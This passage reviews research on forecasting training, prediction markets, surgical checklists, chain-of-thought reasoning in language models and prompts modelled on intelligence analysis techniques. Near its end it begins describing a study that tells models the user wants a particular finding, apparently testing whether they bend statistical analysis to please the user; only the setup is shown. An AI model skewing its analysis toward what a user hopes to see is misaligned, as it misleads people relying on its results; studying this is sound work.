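Some of the volunteers took a course in probabilistic reasoning that lasted less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start from a base rate. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained group over the four years. The gain was modest, but it came from less training than the half-day ACH course and was measured in forecasts of real events.

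The project's researchers had designed the course to reduce biases such as the neglect of base rates. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, later found that nearly all of the benefit came from reducing noise. They had to separate noise from useful variation, and they explain the difference with a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a coin both land heads. Without other information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first result should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the truth, so the variation reflects information. If the forecaster has mistakenly been watching someone else's coin, the forecasts vary just as much but are unrelated to the result, which is noise. A forecaster who believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time will start from 36%, which is bias.

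Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much each change improved the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Change | Through less bias | Through more information | Through less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who forecast alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people who forecast in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
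| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams compared with ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the error of a typical group by about half, roughly twice as much as removing all bias. They suspect that training helped people turn a vague hunch into a number more consistently. Someone who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1, is less likely to use the two interchangeably. Starting from a base rate would also reduce noise, because people who start from the same number end up closer together.

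The split depends on a statistical model, which may count some systematic errors as noise because it fails to describe them. The researchers checked the model on simulated and experimental data and found the same pattern for several interventions, so this misclassification probably does not explain the whole result. The last row of the table mostly shows what good forecasters are like, because the organisers picked the elite teams from the forecasters with the best records. It doesn't show that anyone could become a good forecaster by joining such a team.

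Putting forecasters in teams was the only change that clearly reduced bias. The organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told members to question each other's views. Members could also see one another's forecasts, and an extreme forecast that proved wrong could lower a person's standing. An intelligence agency could copy these conditions without teaching anyone to use a matrix.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's success to training, teams and prediction markets that rewarded rigorous thinking, the elite groups, and better formulas for combining forecasts. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), the best forecasters scored well on reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent longer on each question and changed their forecasts more often. These traits may have preceded their success or resulted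 from it, since people who do well at something tend to put more effort into it.

In two experiments published in 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues trained people to resist specific biases, using either a computer game or a video. The biases included confirmation bias and anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number one hears. The game led players to commit the errors, then gave them feedback on how biased their choices had been and a chance to practise. It lowered scores on tests of bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video lowered them by at least 19% both times.

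Effects that last two months are unusual for such short training, and the game's advantage suggests that practice with personal feedback matters. But the researchers measured each bias separately, with questions written for the purpose. People can become less biased on such a test without becoming more accurate at work, for the reason given in the second row of the office table. A 2019 study used a more realistic task, in which business students decided whether a team should race. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first impression.

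### A prediction market for spies

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in possible events, and the price of a share serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. American intelligence agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money. It had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded regularly.

Stastny and Lehner compared this market with traditional analysis. They turned statements from 41 highly regarded reports into 99 questions for the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market's probabilities were out by an average of 30 percentage points, and the reports' by 42.

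Traders had more recent news to draw on, since they saw the questions at least 13 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead shrank as the delay grew, from 17 points on questions posted within 35 days to 2 points on those posted after more than 50. If news explained the lead, it should have grown with the delay.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a more serious problem in the same data. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening each report. These had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, although each reader had worked alone. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored worse, at 0.252. These estimates also correlated strongly with the readers' own opinions (0.52), so their opinions probably influenced how they read the reports. Mandel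 concluded that the comparison does not show whether the market beats traditional analysis. The market's traders were also volunteers who could choose their questions, whereas ordinary analysts usually cannot choose theirs.

Mandel's criticism is convincing about the report writers' skill, because they may have had better probabilities in mind than the readers could recover from the text. But policymakers also have to recover the probabilities from the text, and are likely to be less practised at it than these readers were. The agencies were losing information by putting forecasts into words, whatever the market's merits.

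The reports were still useful. Readers' forecasts improved to 0.150 after they read them, marginally better than the market's. Sometimes readers learned enough from a report to disagree with it. In 37 cases they moved their forecast away from the report's conclusion, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. Mandel suggests a cleaner test, in which market traders and analysts using conventional methods would answer the same questions.

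### Combining forecasting with analytic techniques

Agencies can use both approaches. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose a way to combine them in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (RAND, May 2026). They want analysts to keep techniques such as scenario planning and red teaming and add three habits from forecasting: reasoning with probabilities, expressing uncertainty in numbers, and writing questions precisely enough to have a clear answer.

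The proposal is practical because an agency can score a scenario that comes with a precise question and a probability. Over a few years, it would learn whether analysts who use the technique forecast better than those who don't. But the technique could also make forecasts worse. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities after considering detailed stories about Quebec, so analysts should probably record their probabilities both before and after working on scenarios. The evidence for forecasting methods comes mostly from people who were not using ACH or red teams, so it can't show how well the combination would work. An agency could find out by randomly assigning analysts to use a technique, forecasting methods or both.

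### When a checklist becomes compulsory

A procedure that works for willing users may do less when an authority imposes it. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a well-studied case. The operating team goes through 19 items aloud, stopping before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm who the patient is and where to cut, and later count the sponges and instruments.

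In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published results from eight hospitals in eight countries, covering about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. In 2010 Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly on their use of it, which in practice made it compulsory.

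In a 2014 paper, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 Ontario hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

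One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published with the study. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but these figures were self-reported. The eight original hospitals had volunteered, and local leaders there had introduced the checklist with training and feedback. Three months may also have been too short for staff at a large hospital to change their habits.

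The early results may instead have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed, and staff knew observers were watching them. Some of the eight hospitals also had more room to improve than Ontario's did. A stronger trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015, introduced the checklist to surgical departments one after another in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, which suggests the checklist can work where staff actually use it.

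The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Ontario's surgeons were completing the checklist without taking it seriously, hospitals should spend more on training and have observers in the operating room. If the original gains were inflated, better compliance would bring only a small improvement. The Ontario study cannot show which explanation is correct, because it recorded when each hospital adopted the checklist but not how teams used it.

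## Does reasoning step by step reduce a model's errors?

Reasoning step by step reduces errors in mathematics and formal logic, often by a lot, but makes little difference to most other kinds of question. The simplest reasoning scaffold only tells the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The effect of this instruction was a striking discovery in 2022, but the instruction now adds little because current models usually reason in writing anyway.

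### Why written steps help

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get the next token, the model passes all the text so far through layers of calculation, which give a probability for every possible token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a difficult sum, so a model that answers at once can do only a limited amount of calculation first.

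If the model writes down intermediate results first, they become part of the text that it works from afterwards. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes this as extending the model's computation beyond its layers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares it to doing a sum in a notebook instead of in one's head. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. (Whether it is the reasoning that really produced the answer is a separate question.)

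Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, worked through the problem step by step. The remaining 10 − 1 = 9 litres of orange drink contain 9 × 2/3 = 6 litres of water. The pineapple drink contains 15 × 3/5 = 9 litres of water, so the mixture contains 6 + 9 = 15 litres of water.

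Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of about the same size, began with "16 liters" and then wrote out its working. It reached 15, subtracted the spilled litre a second time, continued for several more lines and ended by repeating the wrong answer. The researchers picked this problem to bring out the contrast, but it shows why the order matters. Steps written after an answer can't have helped to produce it, and the model generates them from text that already includes the answer. An analyst who reaches a conclusion before looking through the file has a similar problem.

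### Prompted and trained reasoning

A user can get a chain of thought by asking for one, without changing the model. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised this in 2022 by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), they found that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with an ordinary prompt.

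The method also required someone to write new examples for each kind of task. Later in 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that they could add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this sentence improved results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), though often by less than examples written for the task. Written steps also helped early models with trick questions that have an obvious but wrong answer, but the ChatGPT models tested in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* got most of these right even when told to answer briefly without explaining.

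Developers can instead train a model to reason. They have it attempt many problems with answers that a program can check, and adjust it so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) traces this approach from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1, which made it available in an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. These reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked. Qwen3, a later family of models, lets users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

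Reasoning that a prompt requests and reasoning that a model does by default need separate tests. If adding "Let's think step by step" makes no difference to a reasoning model, the most likely explanation is that the model would have reasoned step by step anyway.

### Where the benefit lies

The fullest evidence on prompted reasoning is in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between chain of thought and direct answers. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words by a rule, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

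The researchers then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. Chain of thought raised scores by up to 66.9 points on school maths problems, but it barely helped on questions such as where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. It also helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but up to 95% of that gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer.

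To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan as a formal program, then answer straight from the plan, work through it step by step, or give it to software to execute. On many of the tests, a plan alone accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it step by step helped much more, and using the software usually helped most. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of a calculation, though less reliably than software does.

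For intelligence work, this suggests that writing out steps should help a model multiply the twelve likelihoods for each Zuma tribe, but may not help it judge whether Saddam Hussein meant what he said. Some problems require both judgment and mechanical steps. Chain of thought moderately improved results on murder mysteries in which the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. The solver has to use common sense to decide who had a motive, but then only has to check the three conditions for each suspect.

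The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the finding is about averages. Outside mathematics and formal logic, about a third of the comparisons in Sprague and colleagues' own tests still showed a statistically significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, though nearly half of those were on MMLU and a harder version of it. Direct answers also use less computing power, and Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much, for instance by combining several answers.

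Reasoning step by step makes models less accurate on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step* (2024), Liu and others gave models tasks on which thinking aloud is known to harm people's performance. One was artificial grammar, where the participant sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to judge whether new strings fit. According to *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), chain of thought lowered accuracy, and did so more for strong models than for a weak one. People often learn such patterns without being able to state the rules, so trying to put them into words may lead someone to abandon an accurate impression for a mistaken rule.

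More recent tests of trained reasoning also show mixed results. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what someone meant in a social situation, where the literal reading was wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where it sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe, and found that longer reasoning was associated with failure and moderate reasoning worked best. Models often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Making them reach an answer before matching it to the options reduced this. Heuer similarly hoped to stop analysts from fitting the evidence to a favourite hypothesis.

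### Adding the instruction to models that already reason

Lennart Meincke and others concluded in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) that asking for step-by-step reasoning still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but had negligible benefit for dedicated reasoning models. Pushkin and colleagues found a similar difference among three small models from 2024 on school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of problems each model got right. The last column gives each model's best result with human-written worked examples.

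| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The two models with more training in mathematics gained about two points from the added sentence, while Llama gained 14. Worked examples, the original form of the technique, lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues think that the examples distract models like Mathstral by making them copy an unfamiliar style and format. ACH may hamper the best analysts in a similar way.

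These small gains do not show that reasoning has stopped being useful. Models often write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer, which can make the measured benefit of reasoning too small. Of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, 16 had no safeguard against this.

They therefore measured the benefit in two ways, using 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. In one comparison, they asked for only the final answer but didn't restrict what the model wrote. In the other, they forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the answer for the model and cutting it off after 16 tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen4-Max and counts an answer as long if it has more than 16 tokens.

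| Questions | Long answers when asked for the answer alone | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 79% | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| Logic and language | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |
| School mathematics | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |

The gain over requested answers is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to add the instruction to a prompt. The gain over forced answers, which is up to six times as large, is more relevant to whether written reasoning makes the model more accurate. Forcing the answer may disturb some models, so the larger figure is not a pure measure of reasoning either. But in competition mathematics, the long answers accounted for most of the difference between the two figures.

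Instructions don't reliably stop models from reasoning. When the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", the 29 open-weight models still gave long answers to a third of the school maths problems. Around two-thirds of the long answers on mathematics contained reasoning, while some others only restated the question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models may ignore an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they have been given and go on reasoning.

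A prompt can also suppress reasoning by accident. Ariel and colleagues showed the 29 models five school maths problems with answers but no working, then asked for the answer to a new one. The examples reduced the share of long answers from 44% to 4% and lowered accuracy by nearly six points. When the researchers made the models answer directly, without reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by almost three points. Adding examples to make a model's answers tidier could therefore make them less accurate.

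Sprague and colleagues also requested direct answers rather than forcing them, but checked that the answers came early in the text. Any unnoticed reasoning in those responses would have made chain of thought look less useful than it was. In the later experiment, models wrote long answers more often on mathematics than on logic and language, so the 2024 review probably didn't exaggerate how much more chain of thought helps with mathematics. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the typical gain from chain of thought in the later experiment was only 0.7 points.

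Another test from 2026, by Preet and others, compared prompting techniques with a model's own reasoning mode. According to a summary by Ariel and colleagues, the techniques brought small gains, while switching on the reasoning mode added 2 to 13 points, depending on the model. Users can no longer switch off reasoning in the leading models of three major developers, so telling those models to reason step by step is mostly redundant.

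### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning made leading models of the time less accurate. In the simplest task, they told the model "you have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was snippets of code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

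In their reasoning text, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer and then going back to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions better but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One prompt described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, but the question was how many rooms there were. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. Experienced analysts can make the same kind of mistake when a new case looks like an old one.

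In another task, which was closer to real judgement, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well in this data. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included several real students with their grades. Good forecasters guard against this kind of error in a similar way, by starting from a base rate instead of a plausible story.

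The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They either told the model how much to reason, or let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The second method can mislead, because a mistake may make an attempt longer. In logic puzzles, accuracy fell consistently with length only under the second method, so the extra length there may have resulted partly from the model's difficulties. In the fruit task, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning under both methods.

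The fruit questions were also so easy that reasoning could hardly improve accuracy. Gema and colleagues show that longer reasoning can cause errors, but they chose tasks to demonstrate this, so their results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed highly accurate when they reasoned for longer.

Reasoning step by step can do harm because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step is 99% likely to be right and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps will be right about 90% of the time and a chain of 50 steps about 61%. Extra steps therefore help only if they make the problem easier or let the model catch mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose as reasoning got longer, then fell as errors built up. The best length was shorter for more capable models.

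### Irrelevant detail, rewording and very easy questions

Reasoning gives some protection against irrelevant detail. The 2025 models stayed accurate on an arithmetic test that adds irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. The fruit task was harder for them, perhaps because its distractions looked like part of the calculation. An instruction to consider all the evidence could make such distractions harder to ignore.

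*Opening the Black Box* reports that chain of thought is surprisingly sensitive to phrasing, and that small changes in the input can substantially bias a model's answers. In the experiment with requested answers, changing only the sentence that asked for the final answer altered how often a model reasoned, and its accuracy rose and fell with how often it did so. The wording mattered much less when the researchers forced the model to answer directly.

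The most demanding recent test of consistency is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published on November 24. Its 544 questions should be easy for almost anyone. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions four times and get all 16 answers right.

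The five best of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of answers right on a single try, and could solve every family at least once. But they passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of answers right on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, but gives no figure for how consistent they were over 16 answers.

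Astra's mistakes must cluster in a few families, because it passed 92% of them. If the mistakes had fallen at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row for only about 70% of families. The best models sometimes found the right answer even in families they failed. Those failures were due to noise rather than inability, so taking a majority vote might help. The family score counts repeated attempts and reworded questions together, so we can't tell from it which of the two caused a failure.

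More reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks these errors down further, with 31% of all wrong answers involving a misjudged position, direction or path and 23% involving miscounted objects. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so models got questions with images wrong at least about twice as often as questions without them.

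The likely reason is that a chain of thought works from what the model has already taken from the picture. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If it misreads a letter, it can list the colours in the right order and still be wrong, and further steps will help only if they make it look at the sign again.

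## Do prompts modelled on analytic techniques reduce a model's errors?

Prompts modelled on analytic techniques don't seem to reduce a model's errors by much, although nobody seems to have tested whether ACH itself makes a model's conclusions more accurate. Asking for base rates may slightly improve forecasts, but some more elaborate prompts make them worse. Instructions written by experts in the task can bring large gains, probably because they contain knowledge the model lacks.

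### Three tools for analysts

In *LLM SATs FTW* (2025), Scott Roberts, who teaches cyber security at Utah State University, presented three tools that use a language model to carry out analytic techniques. He thinks the techniques are hard to learn, work best in teams and take too long. The tools are meant to make them practical for an analyst who works alone, without replacing the analyst.

The simplest tool runs starbursting, a kind of brainstorming that produces questions instead of answers. The user enters a topic, and the model uses a single prompt to generate questions beginning with who, what, when, where, why and how. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, it generated questions about who carried out the attack, when the hospital discovered it and what ransom the attackers demanded. The questions were sensible, but nearly all would apply equally well to an attack on a bank.

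The second tool, a key assumptions check, reads a finished report and lists the assumptions it rests on. Roberts tried it on a report about North Korean IT workers and cybercrime. According to a summary of Roberts's companion blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, the tool found 30 assumptions of varying quality. Some of the examples on the slides look more like the report's findings, such as the claim that the workers use false identities and front companies. The report was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so the program split it into pieces, and the model often missed evidence in other pieces. Current models can read much longer documents at once, which should reduce the evidence they miss but not help them tell assumptions from findings.

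The ACH tool sends a language model many separate requests. It first requests a list of hypotheses on a question, such as who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code that an engineer discovered in 2024 in widely used Linux software. It then requests evidence for and against each hypothesis, and a score from −5 to +5 for each item of evidence. Ordinary code adds up the scores, and the analyst gets a table to correct and complete before deciding.

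The tool adds up positive ratings, which Heuer ignored. Because it gathers evidence separately for each hypothesis, a hypothesis can score higher just by having a longer list. For example, six items scored +2 beat two items scored +5. A fact listed under one hypothesis also need not be rated against the others, though Heuer thought that comparison was probably the most important step. The model also supplies the evidence, so anything it gets wrong or fabricates goes into the table unless the analyst notices.

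### One prompt or a program

A developer can instead put the whole procedure into one set of instructions. *Structured Analysis Skill*, an instruction file for an AI assistant, does this for 18 techniques. Starlog's *Teaching AI to Think Like a CIA Analyst* gives a simplified version of the file's ACH instructions. The model must list at least three hypotheses, including unlikely ones that would matter greatly. It then fills in a table with marks from "++" to "--" and looks for the one with the least evidence against it.

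If the model writes the whole matrix in one response, its earlier ratings can influence later ones. It may favour one hypothesis early and then choose ratings to match. A program can prevent this by requesting each rating separately, with only one hypothesis and one item of evidence in each prompt. The model then can't see its other ratings or skip a cell, and ordinary code calculates the totals. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a page in mattdot's wiki on using structured techniques with language models, recommends this design and calls single-prompt ACH a "known failure mode".

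The wiki gives no measurements showing that this reduces errors. It notes that Roberts and another programmer independently arrived at similar designs, and treats their agreement as empirical evidence. But two people can make the same plausible choice without either checking whether it reduces errors.

Separate requests also have drawbacks. The Zuma detainee problem would need 48 of them to fill the matrix. A model given one clue at a time can't detect that two clues overlap, and it might use the strongest rating more freely in one request than in the next, which would add noise. Adding up the ratings correctly also doesn't fix an unsound scoring rule.

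The wiki's main concern, which applies to both designs, is that a model may reach the same conclusion as before and merely present it in a more rigorous format. The wiki lists this first among eight hypotheses to test, and suggests comparing how similar a model's conclusions are with and without a technique. This would show whether the technique changes the conclusions, but not whether it improves them, since the original conclusion may have been right and a new one may be worse. Testing accuracy requires questions with known answers.

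### Thirty-seven ways to ask for a forecast

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) for the probability of each of 100 events, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. All the answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed one instruction.

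The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score. A minus sign means an improvement.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Do a premortem | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
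| Produce three answers and choose the most consistent | +0.009 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two differed significantly from the control prompt, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found significant improvements from the first two and from asking the model to state a general principle first. But its results are less reliable because it didn't account for the same questions and models appearing repeatedly.

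The improvement from the instruction to think about 100 similar cases is about 6% of the average score, close to the smallest benefit of the Good Judgment Project's training for people. But it was the best of 37 results, so luck probably exaggerated it. In a second study with the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues combined this instruction with the one on past frequency, and the improvement was only 0.004. The 100 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit.

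The harm from the Bayesian prompt is surprising, since Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine a base rate with evidence. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of the calculation without reasoning properly about the probabilities. The prompt also made the forecasts more extreme, with an average distance from 50% of 20 percentage points, compared with 13 under the control prompt.

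Bold forecasts score worse than cautious ones when the forecaster knows little. One question asked whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher on December 15 than a week earlier. Without a weather forecast, this is close to a coin toss. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 70% scores either 0.09 or 0.49, which averages 0.29. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%, so they had little knowledge that any prompt could help them use. Boldness can't be the full explanation, though, because step-by-step reasoning also produced bolder forecasts without worsening the scores.

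The results of the prompt asking for three answers should not count against majority voting. Schoenegger and colleagues call this prompt "self-consistency", but that term usually means sampling several answers independently. Their model wrote all three answers in one response, so the second and third could copy the mistakes of the first.

In the second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising instructions, and others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. None significantly improved the forecasts, and one, a five-step procedure written by expert forecasters, made them significantly worse, by 0.023. The model restated the question, gave odds, thought of two or three related statements, estimated the odds if each were true, and then gave a final answer. Forecasts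 made with this prompt averaged 50%, whereas each model's reported average across all prompts was between about 42% and 45%. This resembles what happened when Tetlock's experts considered detailed stories about Quebec, although the researchers did not test whether the cause was the same.

### Twelve techniques for finding hypotheses

Experiments on people have seldom tested whether analytic techniques help them think of the right hypothesis. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in models. They built 988 cases from research papers, company filings, accident reports and similar documents, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once with access to 12 techniques that the researchers had adapted from Heuer and Pherson's textbook, including ACH, brainstorming,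 an assumptions check, devil's advocacy and a premortem. The model chose which techniques to use and passed the results of each to the next.

Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned its judgments into ratings like those of chess players. Nine models' ratings rose with the techniques and six fell, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Across all 15 models, there was almost no relation between a model's original rating and its gain. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest original rating, gained 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58, but the results as a whole don't support the idea that procedures help weak reasoners and hamper good ones.

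The average hides a clear split between fields, which appears when one averages the published ratings of all 15 models in each.

| Field | Average change with techniques | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | −34 | 2 of 15 |
| Social science | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Machine learning | −17 | 5 of 15 |
| IT failures | +13 | 10 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| Accident investigation | +38 | 12 of 15 |

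The changes are modest compared with the roughly 345 points between the highest and lowest ratings, but they suggest that the techniques helped with problems most like intelligence work. The task also differed between fields, since the model submitted one hypothesis in the three scientific fields but could submit several in the other three. Techniques that produce alternatives may help when the judge gives credit for variety but get in the way when the model has to choose one. Zhong and colleagues noticed that models using techniques sometimes produced a rich analysis and then left most of it out of their final answer.

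The judge assessed how well hypotheses fitted the facts, how insightful, varied and useful they were, and how well the model supported them, but not whether they were true. A judge may also give higher scores to the style of answer that the techniques produce. Human experts and a second judge model ranked the models in much the same order as Seed 2.0 Pro did, but no comparison of answers with and without the techniques is reported for either. Because the models combined techniques freely, the results also can't separate the effect of ACH from the effects of the other techniques.

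### Warning a model about its biases

A prompt can also target one bias. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues tried this in 2024 with BiasBuster, a set of more than 13,000 prompts, many of them about student admissions. In some prompts they asked whether to admit an applicant, and in others whether to reject the same applicant, to see whether the wording changed the decision. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models all showed patterns similar to human biases.

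The researchers then had the models rewrite the prompts to remove anything that might bias the answer, and answer the new versions. They reported that this reduced biased patterns without anyone writing examples for each bias. The approach is promising because it removes the misleading words instead of asking the model to resist them. But admissions decisions of this kind have no correct answers, so the experiment shows that the models became more consistent, but they could still have been choosing the wrong students.

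Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tested remedies for anchoring in another 2024 study. They found that a misleading hint in a question pulled the answers of GPT models towards it. It was not enough to tell the model to ignore the hint, to reason step by step, or to reflect on its answer. Giving it hints from several angles, such as a high figure and a low one, did help. This may work partly by making the model choose an answer in between, which is right only if the truth lies there. Still, the study agrees with the forecasting results, where warnings about anchoring and overconfidence made no measurable difference.

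### When the user wants a particular answer

A prompt can introduce a bias as well as remove one. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models an invented dataset of hospital prices before and after a merger. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and did not rise in the others, so the true average rise was about 4% by the end of the period. The models wrote and ran their own statistical code. The data were the same under three prompts. A neutral prompt asked the models to determine whether hospitals raise prices after merging, another said the user wanted to show that they do, and a third said the user wanted to show that they do not.

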